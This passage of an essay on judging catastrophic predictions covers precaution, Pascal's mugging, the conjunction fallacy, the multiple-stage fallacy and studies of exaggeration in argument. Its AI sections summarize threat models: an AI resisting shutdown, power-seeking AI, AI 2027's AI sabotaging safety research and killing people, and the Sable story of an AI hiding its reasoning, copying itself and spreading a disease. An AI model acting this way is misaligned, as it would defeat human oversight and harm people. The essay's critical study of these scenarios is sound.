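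Defenders of precaution can reply that the weak wording doesn't paralyze anyone, since it only rules out using a lack of full certainty as an excuse for inaction. This is true, but it makes the principle rather modest, because few people openly say that governments must wait for full certainty. A better answer is to apply the principle only to serious or irreversible harm with a plausible mechanism. Most options carry no such risk, so the principle would forbid only the few that do. Jonas's distinction between gambling to escape disaster and gambling to improve an already tolerable life also helps, because it favors giving up a benefit over risking a catastrophe.

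Sunstein accepts a version of this himself. He proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which people can't assign probabilities. He thinks a large margin of safety makes sense in those cases, and that regulators should look for the cheapest way to get it. None of these answers settles a case where both options carry a plausible catastrophe, because people then have to judge which is likelier, and they hoped to avoid that judgment.

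### When a vast harm swamps any probability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger sum the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his word is tiny. So the mugger raises the offer until it is worth more than the wallet even when multiplied by that tiny chance, and Pascal hands the wallet over. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging.

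A critic of the drone bill can do the same with threats. The bill was worth 5 units in the earlier example. The critic might say that the register could one day help a world government enslave humanity forever, and count this as a harm of a trillion units. The objection then succeeds if the bill adds a risk of more than five in a trillion, and few people would confidently say that the added risk is smaller than that. If somebody does, the critic can make the imagined harm a thousand times worse. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how large a harm the critic can imagine, and hardly at all on drones.

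This is a problem for both the decision rule and precaution, but ignoring probability altogether makes it worse. King and colleagues discuss what the philosopher Stephen Stich called a "Doomsday Argument", in which any nonzero chance of an immense catastrophe is enough to prohibit an activity. A chemist might make a substance that sets off a chain reaction and destroys the ozone layer, so this principle would require all chemists to stop making new substances. King and colleagues also quote the philosopher Wibren van der Burg, who says that the force of such an argument "depends more upon the horror than upon the likelihood" of the outcome.

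One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But a risk that is negligible when one laboratory takes it may not be when a million do, so the threshold can't apply to each act separately. Another remedy is to assign lower probabilities to larger claims, since someone who can invent a threat can as easily invent a bigger one. This works against the mugger, whose promise is the only evidence for the claim. But it would be a mistake to discount a danger like nuclear war just because it is large, since there is independent evidence for it.

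Competitive debaters often extend a disadvantage until it ends in nuclear war, as in the lesson that led from Arctic development to a war over Taiwan, because hardly any benefit can outweigh that. Their opponents learn to do the same. Against the drone bill, one team could say that fewer hobbyists means fewer engineers, a weaker air force and a war that a stronger air force would have deterred. The other could say that an unregistered drone might stray over a missile base during a crisis and look like an attack. Since both teams now predict a nuclear war, the size of the disaster no longer favors either side, and the judge has to compare the links in their arguments. Hansson similarly observes that in real decisions, almost any action could provoke conflicts that end in a war, and so could inaction. He concludes that people should usually leave this possibility out unless there is reason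 to think it more credible for one option than for another.

### Precaution on both sides of the argument about AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a duty under international law to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They say most experts who warn of this danger consider it too unclear to discount, rather than highly probable. On its own, this would be a mere possibility argument, but they also describe how the disaster could happen. An advanced system might resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching its goals, and people may be unable to state those goals precisely enough to make them safe. This makes the danger plausible, which is what the moderate versions of the principle require.

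Druzin and colleagues answer critics such as John McGinnis, a law professor, who argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits while there is no consensus about existential risk. He would postpone regulating that risk until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing in 2019, warn that applying the precautionary principle to AI will undermine growth, competitiveness and social progress. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, which is a different test from whether that safety is worth its cost. They also point out that Sunstein, whom McGinnis cites against precaution, accepts it for potential catastrophes.

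The critics also argue from consequences, and their argument can easily become a precautionary one. McGinnis suggests that holding back innovation may itself do harm. A medicine that arrives ten years late cannot help the people who died waiting for it, and their deaths are irreversible. Someone who took the strong wording literally could demand that regulators prove a rule harmless before adopting it.

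Hansson's tests are more helpful here than asking which side is being more cautious. Slower growth would be a serious loss but, unlike extinction, one that people could recover from. So the critics need to name a comparable danger that only rapid progress in AI would prevent, perhaps a pandemic, and explain how AI would prevent it. Supporters of regulation have to show that their particular rule would make a disaster less likely. A rule that slows careful companies while careless ones carry on could make one more likely.

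## Whether a detailed or fictional scenario makes a prediction more credible

Critics often tell a story about an outcome they fear so that people will take it seriously. The added detail can make a prediction sound more credible but also makes it less likely to come true. For example, the claim that drone registration will lead to a police state sounds more credible if a drone nearly hits the governor's helicopter, the governor declares an emergency, the police use the register to find people who filmed a protest, and the next legislature makes the emergency powers permanent. For that story to come true, all of these events have to happen, whereas registration could also lead to a police state in other ways.

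### The conjunction fallacy

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in a 1983 article. In their best-known problem, people read a sketch of a woman called Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. Many then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Almost everyone answered correctly when they were not given the sketch.

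Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people make the same mistake in predictions. In July 1982 they tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts who worked on forecasts and plans. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. Students made the same error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America. They estimated its probability at 2.2 percent, but at 3.1 percent when the scenario specified that an earthquake in California caused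 the flood.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to estimate how likely a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland than to estimate how likely both events are. The first probability seems high, which raises their estimate of the second. A critic's story can affect a listener in the same way. Each step makes the next one seem natural, and the listener forgets to ask how likely the first step was.

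The forecasters who did not read about Poland may simply not have thought of an invasion, in which case their estimate of 0.14 percent was too low and the extra detail reminded the other group of a neglected danger. The experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. But a forecaster who learns of a new route to a break should raise the estimate for the break to at least the estimate for that route. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, though they object to using them as the main way of estimating a probability.

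Later research has mostly returned to problems like Linda's. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the error can be "made to disappear" if researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. The economist Jason Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, thinks that Gigerenzer was right to look for weaknesses in the original work but went too far in trying to discredit it. Asking about frequencies makes the error much rarer, as Tversky and Kahneman had already noticed. This helps people who can count cases, but it is less useful for judging a one-off event like a break between two superpowers. People listening to a critic, like the forecasters in Istanbul, also usually hear only one version of the story.

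### Treating a story as something that happened

People sometimes use stories as evidence even when they know the stories are invented. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, described this habit in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They would ask, "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" Yudkowsky thought they were treating the film "not as a prophecy, but as an illustrative historical case."

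Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody had argued that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection and wasn't especially powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition. Vinge had chosen what the character could do, so the novel was not evidence about the effects of a real connection.

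One problem is that storytellers and forecasters have different goals. The essay repeats Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. Even a scrupulous novelist can't write that the hero carried a sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. The novelist has to choose, and every choice adds a detail. Once the story has a short label, such as "a *Matrix* future", people discuss its dozens of separate assumptions as if they were one. In another essay, *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky warns that futurists may be producing detailed histories of the future that are far more plausible than probable.

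An argument can still use an illustrative scenario, which is a story told to show how an outcome could come about, not to predict each event in it. The drone critic's story about the governor could show that a police state is possible, and even plausible if every step fits what people know about emergencies. But it can't show how likely a police state is, and it isn't a precedent.

### Knowing the outcome without knowing the route

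A critic may be sure of an outcome without being able to describe a believable way of reaching it. A beginner playing a chess master can be nearly certain of losing but can't predict the master's moves. If the beginner wrote out the whole game in advance, the sequence of moves would almost certainly be wrong, even though the forecast correctly ended in a loss.

The beginner can be confident of losing to a master without predicting the moves, because masters have played beginners many times and nearly always won. A drone critic who says "I can't tell you how, but registers end in tyranny" needs similar evidence, such as a record of what happened in places that set up registers. Without it, the comparison to chess only gives the critic an excuse not to answer questions.

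Yudkowsky has often used chess to explain why he expects people to lose a conflict with a much more intelligent AI. The comparison is good at showing that not knowing the AI's plan would be no reason to feel safe. It is weaker as a prediction of who would win, because chess players start with equal forces, while people would start the conflict owning the computers, the factories and the power stations. Nobody has seen a conflict of this kind, whereas people have seen millions of chess games end. The argument therefore depends on whether greater intelligence would be enough to overcome people's initial advantage, which we can't learn from chess.

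### The mistake of inventing stages

Breaking an alarming prediction into stages and multiplying their probabilities can lead to the opposite error from the conjunction fallacy, making the prediction seem less likely than it is. Someone who has learned about the fallacy may be tempted to do this with every alarming prediction.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" through the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire to an "endgame". According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so at most about a 2 percent chance of the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied at most a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied about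 75 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

One surprise doesn't show that the original 2 percent was wrong, since unlikely things do happen, and Arbital concedes this. The better evidence against Silver's method is the gap between 25 and 75 percent for the last two stages. Yudkowsky, who named the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" after this case, finds three mistakes that people make when they multiply stages:

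- They don't imagine the earlier stages succeeding. A Trump who had already won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so his odds at the fifth should have been much better than even.
- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the end, so that some of the listed stages aren't necessary.
- They avoid extreme numbers. If every stage gets something between 50 and 80 percent, a person can make any outcome look unlikely by listing more of them.

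A supporter of the drone bill could use the last mistake against the critic who predicts a ban. The supporter could break the question of whether enough owners will register to make a ban cheap into five steps: owners must hear about the law, realize that it applies to them, find the form, pay the fee and keep their address up to date. If each step is given an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is again 33 percent. Someone who answered the original question directly might have said 60 percent.

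Silver blamed himself for a different mistake, saying he had "acted like a pundit" and built no real statistical model. The Princeton neuroscientist Sam Wang (2016) agrees in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, and adds that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time. Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13 percent chance in January, Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*. So he had both broken the question into too many guesses and used guesses where he could have used polls.

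It would be unfair to call multiplying the probabilities of successive stages a fallacy in itself. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of stages to estimate the chance that freezing people after death would let doctors revive them later. Kaufman replied that his figures did assume the earlier stages had gone well, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he would love to be wrong. Someone in the discussion who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament recalled that the best forecasters there routinely broke questions into stages.

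A supporter who estimates the chance of a ban by multiplying the probabilities of the stages it requires can check the result by doing the same for there never being a ban. Those stages might be that no serious accident happens, no party takes up the issue, and every later legislature votes no. If both products come out at 5 percent, the probabilities are too low or the stages are incomplete, because one of the two outcomes has to happen.

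### One fear presented in three ways

Critics of AI development fear that people will build systems that pursue their own goals and take control from humans. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, has objected that all such scenarios depend on a long sequence of conditions, any of which could fail. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Shermer and argues that there are infinitely many pathways to a dangerous AI, so blocking one of them proves little. Shermer's objection holds only if the conditions are all necessary, and Yampolskiy's argument holds only if the pathways don't all depend on the same doubtful step, such as the AI having goals that its makers didn't intend.

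**Numbered premises.** The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) in 2021, when the most capable systems were far weaker than today's. He broke the fear into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand their own situation (65 percent).
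2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems that people deploy do seek power in harmful ways (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity permanently loses control of its future (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

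The product is about 5 percent. No premise mentions a company, a year or a weapon, so the argument doesn't depend on such details. Other people can also test the premises one at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates several of them as separate claims, including the claim that some capable systems will seek power to achieve their goals, and looks for evidence about each.

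The usual complaint is that splitting the estimate into six stages makes the total too low. Nate Soares, who wrote comments on Carlsmith's report, has argued that people should reverse the list, because survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Carlsmith also worried about his framing. He redid the estimate with three broader premises and again got about 5 percent, but he admitted that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and he later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. The list is much more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

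Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story. They wanted to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", knowing that this meant describing only one of many possible futures. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 while China, having stolen one of its models, is only a few months behind. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In the ending that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, the company doesn't slow down, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down a little and people remain in charge.

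Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender called AI 2027 "Big Tech fan fiction" and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction and not of science. Eli Lifland, one of the story's authors, responded to this kind of criticism on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He accepts that most of the specific details are unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AI has in the story, because any exact guess about an AI's goals will probably be wrong. On the main points, such as the pace of progress and whether governments get involved, he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely. He said they wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

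Lifland pointed out that a story can be too cautious. If each month has a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary, an author who always picks the most likely event will write month after month in which nothing extraordinary happens. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about 52 percent, so the sensible-looking story as a whole is more likely to be wrong than right.

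The scenario *AI 2027* gives dates and figures, so people can check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75 percent in July. The scenario had the best model scoring 85 percent on a test of programming skill by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The scenario also put a leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, and Lifland and Kokotajlo now put the lead at 0 to 2 months.

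The latest evidence favors the scenario more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used the AI evaluation organization METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. They concluded that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Under their statistical model, the chance of so large an effect had been below 4 percent, and they said the model had been wrong. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

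This is a good record for a detailed forecast, but the authors did much of the grading themselves, and averaging their predictions individually instead of by category would have raised the February score from about 65 percent to 75. More importantly, the predictions that have come due are mostly about money, computing power and programming. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found those largely right but the forecasts of social, economic and regulatory effects badly off. Someone using the scenario to argue about a law needs the latter forecasts, because they concern how people and governments will react. Nobody can yet grade the ending, in which the AI turns on people.

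*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is mostly argument, but the middle is a story about an AI called Sable, made by an invented company called Galvanic. While working on hard mathematical problems, Sable concludes that it would do better without human control. It hides its reasoning, copies itself onto other computers, earns money, recruits human helpers and eventually spreads an engineered disease, and in the end everybody dies.

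Yudkowsky criticized the use of fictional evidence in a 2007 essay and later co-wrote the Sable story. The story is consistent with the essay, since he and Soares don't treat Sable as an observed case. They say they invented the route and are predicting only the ending, and that the reasons for the ending are in the other chapters. But a disclaimer doesn't stop a vivid story from affecting readers. Those who are more frightened by the disease than by the argument may have made the same mistake as the forecasters in Istanbul, who gave a scenario a higher probability when it had more detail.

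Some reviewers also complained that Sable becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, before anybody has learned from the failures of a slightly weaker AI. The authors can reply that the story needed some route to its ending and this was only one possibility. That reply works only if a gradual increase in Sable's abilities would still lead to the same ending.

### Changing the details

People can test any scenario by changing one detail at a time, keeping the rest as realistic as they can, and checking whether the outcome stays the same. If it does, criticizing that detail does little to weaken the prediction. If the outcome changes, the prediction depends on that detail, and whoever presents the scenario should give evidence for it.

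The drone critic's police-state story is less credible because it depends on particular details. Without the near miss, the governor has no emergency to declare, and if the governor respects the courts, the powers lapse. The story about a ban is more credible because its main step, that a list of owners makes a ban cheaper to enforce, holds no matter who proposes the ban or why.

The interview with Lifland allows a similar test of *AI 2027*. He says the biological weapon is replaceable, because a takeover is "overdetermined" once everyone relies on AI systems that have other goals. Yet he puts the chance that such systems would kill all humans at less than 50 percent, since keeping people alive would require very little of them. So, by his account, the prediction that humans lose control depends much less on the story's details than the prediction that they die. It is less clear how much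 the number of leading companies matters. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that the story might go differently with three equally advanced companies, Lifland was unsure, partly because he didn't know whether their AIs would cooperate. This detail is important to vary because the race is now much closer than the story assumed.

One attempt to write a hopeful scenario ending, in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, failed because the authors couldn't find a version that seemed realistic. It would have required the countries involved to cooperate more than the authors thought they would. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this experience into advice that anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, since they will often run into difficulties that an abstract argument hides. A bill's sponsors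 could do this as usefully as its critics.

Authors who believe in a scenario's ending will easily reach it again when they rewrite the story, so other people should write some of the versions. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. For Sable's story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the most informative rewrites would come from people who expect gradual progress and several competing AIs. If they can't find a believable way for people to notice the danger and stop it, the book's argument is stronger. If they do find one, Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why events wouldn't go that way.

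## Whether exaggeration costs a critic credibility

A critic of the drone bill can predict a ban or a police state. The police state is much less likely but more alarming, so the critic may be tempted to lead with it. Whether this is a mistake depends on the audience. People who already hate the bill may repeat the claim. An undecided legislator may be scared into voting no, or may conclude that the critic has no serious objection. A legislator who votes yes and then sees no police state may ignore the critic's warning about the next bill.

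Most of the experiments measure how people without a strong opinion react to one short message, and some also measure what they think of the speaker. Very few follow participants over time, although speakers usually build up or lose credibility over years.

### Slightly stretched arguments

Three experiments in Germany tested reasons that people find a little hard to believe, as opposed to plain lies. Participants read a mock newspaper article about a fictional member of the European Parliament who had voted for a "Euro-tax", which would give the European Union revenue that its member states do not control. In some versions he said the tax would advance a goal that participants found fairly believable, such as social justice. In others he named a goal they found more doubtful, such as free markets. On a validity scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the doubtful reasons 15 points lower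 in one experiment and 7 or 8 points lower in the other two.

Both Brueckner and the tax were less popular when he gave a doubtful reason. The table shows the difference in points out of 100.

| Participants | Loss of support for the politician | Loss of support for the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 332 people in a Berlin laboratory | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,306 people representative of German voters | 6.1 | 6.4 |
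| 348 people in a laboratory, whose article also quoted an opponent of the tax | 7.7 | 1.3 (not significant) |

These losses are noticeable for such mild exaggeration. But the loss of support for the tax nearly disappeared when the article also quoted an opponent, and real debates usually have opponents. Brueckner still lost support in that experiment, so exaggeration may hurt the person who uses it more reliably than it hurts the cause.

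In the largest experiment, Brueckner scored 10.2 points higher, and the tax 8.4 points higher, among participants who read a doubtful reason from him than among those who read that he had given none. If this holds for objections too, a stretched objection will hurt a critic who could have made a good one, but may help a critic who has no good one to make. That would help explain why people keep stretching arguments.

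The experiments compared different claims, whereas a drone critic who goes from "cheaper to ban" to "police state" inflates a single claim. People may also care more about social justice than about free markets, but the losses remained after a statistical adjustment for how much participants supported each goal, so that difference probably doesn't fully explain them. All the reasons in the experiments also promised something good, while a critic predicts something bad.

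### Adding a weak argument to a strong one

Many critics would mention both the ban and the police state, on the theory that an extra argument can't weaken their case. In an online survey of 249 people, described in an article from the Rotman School of Management in Toronto, 59 percent thought a high number of arguments would be more persuasive than a low number.

However, adding weak arguments can make a strong one less persuasive, a finding known as the dilution effect. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch (2024) looked for this effect in four experiments. Participants read a message in favor of a project, containing either one strong argument or the same argument preceded by three or four others. They then rated the project on a five-point scale.

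| Project | Participants | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural center | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | not tested |
| Rerouting a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | not tested |
| Health checks for young adults | 123 | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

The cultural center is the exception, because the supposedly weak arguments helped there. Obermaier and Koch noticed that participants hadn't found those arguments especially weak, rating a new window and better lighting a little over 3 out of 5 for strength, compared with 4.2 for saving energy. The gap between the strong argument (a journey 30 minutes shorter) and the weak ones (fewer curves, less noise and less vibration) was larger in the railway experiment. So Obermaier and Koch predicted that clearly weak arguments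 would hurt and moderate ones would help, and tested this with the health checks. Support fell when the message added a free video about cholesterol and a break from the daily routine. It rose when the message instead added diet tips, a check for emotional stress and savings for the health system.

They describe two ways people might combine arguments. People who add treat each argument as a separate reason, so even a weak one moves them a little further. People who average form an overall impression of the case, so a weak argument lowers it. Participants who saw only the weak railway arguments rated the project 2.70, and those who saw only the strong one rated it 3.75. Those who saw both rated it 3.47, which is between the two, as expected if people average. The three weak arguments together counted for about a quarter of the result. The cultural center scored 3.49 with the weak arguments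 alone, 3.88 with the strong one alone, and 4.22 with both. The combined score is higher than either separate score, so those readers must have been adding.

The losses were small, between 0.3 and 0.5 points. Obermaier and Koch also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. The difference in the railway experiment would fall just short of significance on the usual two-sided test.

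A police state is also a different kind of weak argument from a free video, because it would be terrible but is very improbable, while the video is real but trivial. Obermaier and Koch suggest, but did not test, that flimsy arguments might do even more damage because people may notice an attempt to manipulate them. They also chose topics that participants knew little about and always put the weak arguments first.

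The preprint *When Less is More* tested dilution on legal questions and AI regulation, which are closer to the disputes in which critics predict disasters. In its first study, adding a weak argument seemed to make the case less persuasive. The second study did not reproduce the result. The third found a narrower effect, where a weak argument reduced persuasion when it went against what the reader already thought. That is a problem for a critic of the bill, who most needs to convince its supporters.

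The Rotman article offers a possible reason for such mixed results. Its author, working with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala of Stanford, proposed that using many arguments has both a benefit and a drawback, which may cancel out. The evidence so far suggests that adding a fairly good objection helps a critic a little, while adding a clearly bad one does nothing or hurts.

### How a weak argument can be worse than none

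A weak argument can backfire even when it is presented alone. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman described it in 2011, and an announcement from their employer, Brown University (2011), gives an example. Participants judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that a bill in Congress would give buyers a $250 tax credit thought this less likely than those who had read nothing about the bill, even though other people judged the credit by itself to be evidence in favor.

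The effect also appeared when participants could win money. In *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, Scharfenberg (2011) describes a study of 98 people about a month before the 2010 midterm elections. All of them read that the elections were coming, and some also read that a Republican in a close race in Colorado had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper. Participants could take $10 for certain, or $30 if the Republicans won the House. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should gamble if the chance of a Republican victory is above one in three. Those who had read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble than those who had not, although the news was mildly good for the Republicans.

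According to Fernbach and his colleagues, this happens because people who hear a weak cause think about whether it would be enough to produce the outcome, and neglect the other causes that might. When people hear no cause, they supply their own, which is probably better. By this account, a critic who says that the register will lead to a ban because a few officials dislike drones may be less convincing than one who just says that a ban is likely, since listeners may think of better reasons.

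Sloman concluded that politicians can undermine an opposing position by emphasizing its weakest argument. Exaggerating therefore also hurts a critic by giving the sponsor a weak argument to attack. If the critic predicts both a ban and a police state, the sponsor can spend the whole debate on the police state. Philosophers call this a "weak man", because the speaker attacks something the opponent really said but picks the weakest part of it.

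Another explanation is that listeners consider the speaker's motives. If a critic is trying hard to win and offers only a poor reason, the listener may infer that there aren't any good ones. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested this idea with a game in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*. Five sticks, each from 1 to 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one.

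Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is weak evidence for "longer", because if the other four average 5 inches, the whole set averages 5.2. But a contestant who wants to win should show the longest stick. If the longest is only 6 inches, the others lie between 1 and 6, and the whole set probably averages about 4. The judge should therefore move toward "shorter".

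In the experiment, 723 people first said which stick they would expect a contestant to show, then played the judge. They marked their belief on a scale from 0 (certainly shorter) to 100 (certainly longer), with 50 as neutral. Two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, these people moved against the contestant who had shown it, to an average of about 35. The other third did not expect contestants to lead with their best stick, and they stayed at 50. The weak evidence therefore backfired only with people who assumed it was the best the speaker had.

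The model behind the game uses the same Bayesian rule for revising beliefs as Hahn and Oaksford's theory. Here the evidence is what the speaker chose to say, so the listener considers how likely the speaker was to say it in each state of the world. One number in the model sets how strongly the speaker wants to win. When it is zero, listeners take evidence at face value, and the higher it is, the more they read into the absence of stronger evidence.

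The same calculation works for the drone critic, with invented figures. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the critic has solid evidence of harm. The legislator also thinks that a critic with solid evidence would lead with a warning about a police state 10 percent of the time, and a critic without it 50 percent of the time. If the critic leads with that warning, the probability that the critic has solid evidence falls to about 17 percent. The legislator can draw this conclusion without any view about police states, as long as they think that people with better arguments tend to use them.

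This is a good explanation, but the game differs greatly from a debate. Contestants had to show a real stick, so they could not lie, and the game tests weak evidence rather than exaggeration. Everyone also knew how long a stick could be, whereas a legislator may not know how strong an objection to a drone register could be. Barnett and colleagues did not try to change what participants expected of the contestants, so the people who expected the strongest stick may have differed from the rest in other ways. Their model predicted the judgments only slightly better than rivals that ignored the speaker's motives. The explanation also can't be complete, because Fernbach and his colleagues found the same effect when participants bet on whether milk would spoil after a power cut, where the evidence was about a refrigerator and not part of a speaker's case.

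What a critic should do depends on which explanation is right. If listeners neglect other causes, the critic should leave out weak reasons even when nobody suspects a motive. If listeners draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of reasons, the critic can limit the damage by explaining that choice, for example by saying, "I'll start with the smallest problem and come to the ban afterward."

### What people conclude about the speaker

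When someone says that a small step will end in disaster, listeners learn something about the speaker as well as the step. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, ran four small studies of what listeners learn from such arguments. They used 24 examples, including one that legalizing voluntary euthanasia will end with involuntary euthanasia becoming legal.

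In one study, 23 people wrote down what they could infer about the speaker's attitude. In 77 percent of the answers, they said that the speaker opposed the proposal. In another study, 45 students rated how bad each predicted outcome was and how strongly the argument implied that people should reject the proposal. The worse they rated the outcome, the more strongly they tended to think the argument implied rejection, with a correlation of 0.85.

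On average, the same students put the chance of the bad outcome at 18 percent in general and at 25 percent if the proposal went ahead. So they accepted that the proposal made the outcome more likely, but still thought it would probably not happen. This suggests that if a critic warns of a police state instead of a ban, listeners will be surer that the critic hates the bill but won't necessarily expect a police state.

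Haigh and colleagues then varied what readers knew about the speaker. They tracked the eye movements of 24 students reading short stories in which a character made one of the arguments. Readers slowed down at the predicted disaster if the story had said that the character supported the proposal, taking about 2.2 seconds to get past it instead of 1.9. Another 45 students rated such arguments as less persuasive when they clashed with the speaker's known views. On average, these students did not find the arguments persuasive even when the speaker sincerely opposed the proposal. The study didn't compare moderate and extreme predictions made by the same speaker, so it doesn't show that more extreme predictions make a speaker less credible.

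A critic can also exaggerate what a bill says rather than what it will lead to, as some opponents of a 2024 California bill on AI safety did. Distorting an opponent's position to make it easier to attack is called a straw man. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested its effects in three experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's case accurately, misrepresented it, or didn't restate it, and gave the same argument for the other charity in all three cases.

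- **Trust:** participants rated B's trustworthiness 0.39 points lower on a seven-point scale after a misrepresentation than after an accurate restatement, and 0.35 lower than when B left A's case alone. These are small effects, of about a third of a standard deviation.
- **Reasonableness:** B's reply scored 0.74 and 0.67 points lower on the same two comparisons, or about half a standard deviation.
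- **Persuasion:** misrepresentation made no significant difference, either to how far participants agreed with B or to which charity they would choose.

Participants thought less of a speaker who distorted the other side's view, but they were just as willing to accept that speaker's argument. This seems sensible, because B's unfairness to A did not weaken B's reason for supporting the charity. It also means that a critic who checks only whether people agree may never notice a loss of trust. Younis suggests that the loss might matter later, when the speaker makes an argument that depends on trust, but the experiments did not test this. Restating the opponent's view accurately gave speakers no advantage over saying nothing about it.

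Earlier experiments suggest that distortion works best on people who aren't paying much attention. Younis describes a 2009 study by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman in which people chose between two invented candidates for office. A straw man made no difference overall, but it helped the candidate who used it when participants believed the election was in a distant state. It had no effect when they believed the election was in their own state. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable*, found that people accept a straw man more readily when it distorts the other side's argument than when it distorts the position itself. In later experiments, the same group found that people were less willing to accept a distortion introduced with the French word for "since", perhaps because the word drew attention to the distortion.

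### People who already agree

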